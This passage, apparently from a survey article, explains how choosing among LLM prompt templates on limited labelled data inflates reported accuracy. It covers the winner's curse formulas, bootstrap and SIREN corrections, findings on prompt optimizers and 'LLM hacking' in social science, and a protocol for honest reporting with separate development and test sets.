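| Subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Subtype | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7 | 68.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Subtype | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3 | 88.0 | 17.1 | 15.6 |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine settings, by 7 points on average across all nine. Accuracy fell in seven, by 4 points on average and by more than 10 in the worst case. The joint method is meant to maximize accuracy minus flip rate, and on that measure it did clearly better than the accuracy-only method in five settings and worse in three. The search is therefore quite noisy, as expected with 50 examples per task.

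A template can also have a low flip rate and still be useless, since a model that always gives the same answer never flips. The largest improvement in the table, for Llama-4 Maverick on applicability, left the model with 52.7% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, so it may have been giving nearly the same answer every time. Kolbeinsson and colleagues do not report how often it gave each answer, which would show whether it was.

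Their other experiments suggest that accuracy and confidence are poor indicators of stability. For Llama 3 70B, templates with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. For the small medical model MedGemma 4B, answers that stayed the same under paraphrasing tended to be more confident, but the correlation was weak (0.20).

Whether stability is worth 4 points of accuracy depends on who will reword the template. A hospital that never edits its template loses accuracy by choosing the more stable one and gains little. Kolbeinsson and colleagues consider a different case, in which software vendors, hospitals and individual teams each adapt the same instruction. The most useful figure in that case would be the average accuracy over the paraphrases, which the study doesn't report. A template with 63% accuracy and a 31% flip rate could do much worse than 63% once somebody edits it, or about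 as well if wrong answers flip as often as right ones.

Combining several templates is an alternative to finding a stable one. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* because they considered a single generated template unreliable. They worked with dental notes that could not leave the institution. Each small model wrote 20 templates for every type of item, and the system kept up to three of the best, chosen on notes separate from the 1,000 used for the final test. It then returned every item that any of the chosen templates found, which protects against a wording that misses items but keeps the false positives of every chosen template.

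## Why the best template's score is inflated

A researcher who tries several templates on the same labelled notes and reports the highest score will usually overstate that template's accuracy on new notes. The highest score partly reflects luck on the notes used for testing, and that luck does not carry over. Selection inflation is the difference between the reported score and the template's accuracy on new notes. It is also called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

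*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes more than one way to measure the winner's curse. Suppose the winning template scored 0.87 but has a true accuracy of 0.80, while the best template scored lower but has a true accuracy of 0.82. The curse is 0.07 measured against the winner's true accuracy and 0.05 measured against the best template's. Selection inflation is the first measure, the shortfall a hospital would notice after adopting the winning template.

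### How luck picks the winner

Let p be a template's true accuracy, the share of notes it would get right if the supply of notes were endless. A test on m notes gives p plus some noise, because one sample happens to contain easier notes than another. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the noise has a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p) / m)

With p = 0.80 and m = 100, σ is 0.04, so about two-thirds of samples will give this template a score between 0.76 and 0.84.

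Now take twelve templates that all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and suppose for the moment that their noise is independent. Any one of them has about a 7% chance of scoring above 0.86. The chance that at least one of the twelve does so is 1 − 0.933¹², or 56%. On average, the highest of N scores is

p + κ × σ

where κ is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For twelve templates κ is 1.63, so the best one looks 0.065 too good. For 100 templates κ is 2.51 and the best one looks 0.10 too good. (Exact calculation gives slightly less, 0.063 and 0.094, because a score of 0.80 has less room above it than below.) A common shortcut for κ is √(2 ln N), but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that it holds only for large N. For four candidates it gives 1.67, when the right value is 1.03.

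Luck also makes the worst template's score too low, by an expected 0.065 for twelve equally good templates. The expected gap between best and worst is therefore 2κ noise units, or about 3.3 for twelve templates and 5.0 for 100. The table applies this to the example.

| Templates tried | κ | Best template looks too good by | Expected best–worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.047 | 0.09 |
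| 12 | 1.63 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.086 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.110 | 0.22 |

Every template in the table is equally good, so the gap between the best template's score and its true accuracy is entirely noise. The gap grows quickly over the first dozen templates and slowly after that. Testing on more notes is a more reliable way to shrink it, but halving the noise takes four times as many notes.

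The inflation is smaller on average if the templates differ in true accuracy. The winner's noise can't exceed the largest noise in the group, and it equals the largest noise when all the templates are equally accurate. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) works out the general case, in which the candidates have unequal true means.

A researcher can also estimate how much of the observed spread in scores is real. Variances add, so if twelve scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, the real differences have a standard deviation of about √(0.05² − 0.04²) = 0.03. For the smallest clinical test sets, where the rarer class had three patients, little of the spread may remain after subtracting the noise.

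### Noise that templates share

Independent noise is an unrealistic assumption, because all the templates face the same notes. A sample with many easy notes raises every score together. Let ρ be the correlation between two templates' noise. The score of template i is then

p + σ√ρ × S + σ√(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

where S is luck that all the templates share and Eᵢ is luck that belongs to template i. S can't affect which template wins, and it averages out to zero over many samples. Only Eᵢ inflates the winner's score, so

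inflation = κ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

"Decision System Engineering" gives the same scaling. With ρ = 0.75, every inflation and gap in the table falls by half. The score of the best of twelve templates is then inflated by 0.033, and that of the best of 100 by 0.05.

There is an easy way to find ρ for templates with equal accuracy. Let d be the share of notes on which one template is right and the other wrong. Then ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)), and the formula simplifies to

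inflation = κ × √(d / 2m)

In the example, templates that differ in this way on 8% of the notes have a ρ of 0.75. If the templates are all right and wrong on the same notes, trying more of them causes no inflation. In runs by Hu and Tang, rewriting an instruction changed the verdict on very roughly 3% to 20% of examples. With 100 notes, disagreement in that range would inflate the score of the best of twelve templates by 0.02 to 0.05.

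### Why F1 needs resampling

The formula for σ doesn't work for F1, which is a ratio of counts, not an average of right and wrong answers. Errors also cluster within notes, because one unreadable output can lose every drug in a note. The clinicians' drug extraction task has 202 notes and 10,575 drug mentions. For a model that scores 0.43, treating every mention as a separate test gives a noise of 0.005, while treating every note as one test gives 0.035. The first figure is surely too small, and the second is only a guess.

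The bootstrap avoids this choice by measuring the noise directly:

1. Draw 202 notes at random from the 202, with replacement, so that some notes appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every template's F1 on the notes in this draw.
3. Repeat both steps a thousand times or more.

The standard deviation of a template's F1 across the draws estimates the noise in that score. Because every template uses the same draws, the results also show how much of the noise the templates share.

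A researcher can estimate the inflation by picking the highest-scoring template in each draw, subtracting its F1 on the original notes from its F1 in that draw, and averaging the differences. This estimate tends to be too low because it treats the original scores as the true ones, and luck makes those scores differ more than the templates really do. If the templates are equally good, the estimate is only about 70% of the true inflation.

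### Measurements on real sets of prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (preprint, August 2026) measures selection inflation on three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), sentences by subjectivity (Subj) and news items by topic (AG News). It uses two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each combination of task and model tested, a table records which prompts got which examples right. Drawing prompts and examples from the table simulates many searches for the best prompt without running the model again.

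The simulated searches tried between 1 and 100 prompts on 20 to 200 examples. Inflation grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of examples, as the formula predicts. The preprint highlights an inflation of 0.088 on Subj, for the best of 100 prompts on 100 examples. On all three tasks, simulation also reproduced the inflation of a real automatic search that evolved its prompts over several rounds.

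The preprint then estimates how many independent prompts would behave like the full set. One method uses the correlations between prompts, and the other finds the number of independent prompts that would produce the observed inflation. By both methods, 105 to 111 real prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones.

The abstract says this is why real sets of prompts inflate scores "beyond the independent-candidates textbook case", but its own figures suggest the opposite. κ is about 2.5 with 105 independent prompts and about 0.8 to 1.0 with three or four, so a set that behaves like three or four independent prompts inflates scores far less than the textbook case. The 0.088 on Subj is also consistent with the textbook limit. The independent formula gives 0.10 for an accuracy of 0.80 and 0.125 for an accuracy of 0.50, and it falls below 0.088 only for accuracies above about 0.86.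 The preprint's test of corrections is further evidence, because the correction that assumes independent prompts subtracts far too much.

The figures are not fully consistent. On 100 examples σ is at most 0.05, so the score of the best of four independent prompts should be inflated by at most about 0.05 on average, well below 0.088. The effective number of prompts is probably based on a different measure of noise, perhaps one that includes real differences in quality, so using it in the formula for σ would be risky.

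Contrary to the expectation stated in the preprint, prompts that a language model generated from scratch were less diverse than handwritten prompts or paraphrases. Their effective number was 2–4% of the actual number, compared with 14–24% for the other two kinds. Part of this gap may come from group size. If a group of ten and a group of eighty both behave like two independent prompts, the percentages are 20% and 2.5%.

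The preprint compares six ways to report the winner's score:

- report it unchanged
- split the development set and use one part to choose and the other to score
- subtract a theoretical limit on the inflation, based on the full number of prompts
- subtract the same kind of limit, based on the effective number
- choose on one part of the data, score on another, swap the roles and average the results (cross-fitting)
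- estimate the inflation with a bootstrap and subtract it

The correction based on the effective number matched or beat every other method on mean squared error, which penalises both bias and scatter. The correction based on the full number did worse than no correction. Splitting the data removes the bias but leaves fewer examples for scoring, so the result is noisier.

A researcher with a fixed number of model runs also has to choose between testing more prompts and testing more examples. The preprint found that using almost all the runs for more examples worked best on tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, but that trying more prompts still helped where there was room to improve.

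### Searches that choose many times

Automatic tuning makes the problem worse because it repeatedly selects on the same data. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a model writes four new versions of its current instruction, scores them on a fixed set of examples and adopts the best one if it beats the current one. They measured real accuracy on 600 separate examples. The tasks were classifying questions by type (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

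After up to 20 rounds, the loop's score was 13 to 20 points above the real accuracy when it used 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. The formula for a single choice doesn't cover this case, because the loop keeps an instruction that scored well by chance, and later versions have to beat that score.

An instruction search can show gains that do not appear on fresh data. Hu and Tang restarted the search with Qwen3.5-4B from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 examples, the search showed average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77 in the four planned runs. On fresh data, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

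GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, showed the same pattern. Choosing on 16 examples, it reported an improvement of 38.8 points on TREC when the real one was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77 when the real one was 1.2. With 256 examples the reported and real gains were within 3 points of each other. GEPA's final instructions were about as accurate with 16 examples as with 256, so the small set mainly damaged the report. MIPROv2, another optimizer, also found better instructions for TREC when it had more examples. (GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so this does not discredit their published gains.)

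Hu and Tang's model of a single round suggests a correction for anyone who has only the original scores. The best template's lead over the average is partly real and partly luck, and the real share is

h² = real variance / (real variance + noise variance)

If twelve templates average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.04, the real variance between templates is 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009. The real share of the measured variance, h², is then 0.0009 / 0.0025 = 0.36. If the best template scored 0.88, which is 0.08 above the average, a better estimate of its accuracy is 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.08 ≈ 0.83. In Hu and Tang's data, the best template's real lead with 16 examples was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

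A small set of unused examples worked better for a whole search. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused examples removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, down from about 15. Confirming a gain of 3 points would take a few hundred unused examples.

### The SIREN protocol

SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN) is a method for estimating the accuracy of tuned prompts without scoring them on the data that chose them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed it for use after an automatic search has finished. The steps are:

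1. Run the search on its own data and freeze the shortlist of prompts that it keeps.
2. Take a separate pool of labelled examples and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. A prompt's weight is proportional to e^(score/τ), where a smaller τ favours the best prompts more strongly.
4. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average.
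5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, ten times in the experiments, and average the results.
6. Work out how much each example contributed to the result, both directly and by shifting the weights. Then vary those contributions at random 2,000 times to get a confidence interval.

The researchers tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The pools held 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. The shortlists had ten prompts for random search and six for DSPy, a software framework for tuning prompts. The researchers compared each method's score with a common reference value and checked whether the score led to the right conclusion about whether the tuned prompts beat the default one.

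| Subject and search | Winner's score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Right verdicts, winner's score | Right verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

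Most of the 1 to 3 points of inflation that the table seems to show in the winner's score come from the choice of reference. That reference is the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule, and the experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. Suppose one of ten prompts scores 0.40 and the other nine score 0.30. The best prompt gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others gets 9.9%, so SIREN reports 0.311, barely more than the plain average of 0.310. Much of the gap between 0.311 and the winner's 0.40 may be a real difference in quality, which would benefit a user who deploys the best prompt.

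Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared each method with a target that matches its own rule. In that comparison, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases. But this second check treats the pool of questions as the whole population, so it cannot detect luck in the pool itself. Even so, the independent formula limits the average inflation to about 2 points for ten prompts and a pool of this size. Selection inflation is a minor problem with over a thousand examples and a short list of candidates.

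Their simulations are better evidence that inflation is a real problem with fewer examples and more candidates. They gave every candidate the same true accuracy, about 0.60, and tested each on 500 examples. The winner's score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.4 points of the true value. In a related simulation with 50 candidates, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time.

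The simulations also compared two systems with the same accuracy, one with 50 candidates to choose from and the other with three. The system with 50 got the higher best score 94% of the time. A company that tries 50 templates on its own model and three on an equally good competing model would therefore nearly always appear to have the better one.

### Choosing on the test data

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho raised the related objection that studies of models learning from a handful of examples had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Without this extra data, the selection methods they tested did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. The objection holds even if the final score comes from data that played no part in choosing the prompt, because a user with only a handful of labelled examples could not have found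 that prompt.

Choosing a template directly on the test set is a more serious fault, and readers cannot detect it from the prompt. Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, demonstrated this with GPT-4.1 and ten planning problems. He reworded one prompt until the model solved 80% of the problems, then reworded another to lower the score until it solved 30%. The first prompt asks the model to narrate a story in which each action unfolds step by step, and the second asks it to reason through the plan as an AI planner. Both look reasonable, and most people would probably guess that the second scored higher.

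The formula suggests that the prompts may not differ much in quality. With ten problems and an accuracy near 0.55, σ is 0.16, so the expected gap between the best and worst of a dozen equally good prompts is 3.3 × 0.16, or about 0.5, which is the gap Silver reported. He doesn't say how many wordings he tried, and real differences may have contributed, so only a test on new problems could show whether some prompts are better.

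Silver deliberately exaggerated what researchers usually do by accident. A researcher rewords a prompt after a disappointing result, reruns the test, and repeats this over several months without counting the attempts. Silver doesn't object to prompt engineering on separate data, but he admits he doesn't know how to honestly describe a process that amounted to changing the words until they worked.

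### Choosing a prompt for its conclusion

Researchers often use extracted data to test a hypothesis, and they can choose a prompt, knowingly or not, because it gives an interesting result. *Large Language Model Hacking* measures how often this would work. Baumann and colleagues replicated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. With the labels from each combination of model and prompt, they tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

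For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68.3% at least one reversed it. The search covered at least 90 combinations per task. If 90 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99%. The labels are not independent, so the comparison is rough, but a search this wide would probably produce a high figure.

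The error rate for a researcher who picks one combination at random is more worrying, because it involves no search. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with the smallest. Most of the errors were missed effects. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for hypotheses close to the threshold for statistical significance.

When the researchers analysed what predicted a wrong conclusion, the choice of prompt contributed less than 1% of the explained variance, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's accuracy. This is weaker evidence against prompt choice than readers might expect from the warning in the abstract that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to make almost anything look significant. Only 36% of the prompts were paraphrases written for the study, and the search also covered models from 1 billion parameters up to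 GPT-4o. A researcher restricted to one good model and five paraphrases would find it much harder to reach a chosen conclusion, though the 31% error rate would remain a problem.

Human labels protected best against false positives. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction. But with so few labels, many real effects go undetected.

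### Choosing and reporting a template honestly

The standard remedy is the split into development and test sets that Wei and colleagues used, with some precautions:

1. Divide the labelled notes into a development set and a test set before trying anything, and keep all the notes of one patient in the same set.
2. Fix the scoring rule and the parser, and write the templates.
3. Score all the templates on the development set and choose one.
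4. Run the chosen template once on the test set, and report that score with its standard error.
5. Report how many templates were tried, including discarded drafts and small rewordings.

Selection does not inflate the test score, because the luck that helped the template on the development set does not carry over to the test set. This holds only if the test score plays no part in choosing the template. Scoring three equally good finalists on the test set and reporting the best score adds up to 0.85 noise units of inflation, or 0.034 with 100 notes at an accuracy of 0.80. If a researcher rewords the template after a disappointing test result, the test set becomes a second development set, and an uninflated score requires new notes.

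The same procedure suits fact recall and tuning a separate template for each model. In fact recall, a lucky score can exceed the share of facts the model has stored.

When labels are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves fewer for choosing a template, and the final score is still imprecise. A researcher who tests on 100 of 200 notes gets a score with a standard error of 0.04. In cross-fitting, the researcher chooses a template on each half of the notes and scores it on the other half. This uses all 200 notes for scoring and usually gives a steadier average. But the two halves may yield different templates, and the average then measures the selection procedure rather than any particular template.

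A clean test score doesn't prove that the researcher found the best template. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports a similar problem with rankings of models. In data modelled on a public leaderboard, the top model was truly the best only 0–58% of the time when the prompts were resampled. The paper proposes publishing all the models that could plausibly be the best, and a researcher could do the same with templates. If five templates are statistically indistinguishable, people can choose the shortest or the one that produces the cleanest JSON.

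Readers can better judge the development score if they know how many prompts were tried. *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends registering the model and prompt choices in advance and reporting every combination tested. Silver passes on a suggestion from a colleague, Nishanth Kumar, to paraphrase the published prompt with a language model and report the paraphrases' scores next to the main result. If the paraphrases score far lower, the published score depends on the exact wording, or on luck in choosing it.

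A report on the running example could cover all of this in a few sentences: "We tried 12 templates on 100 development notes. The best scored 0.87, the median 0.80 and the worst 0.74. We then ran the best template once on 100 test notes, where it scored 0.81 with a standard error of 0.04."
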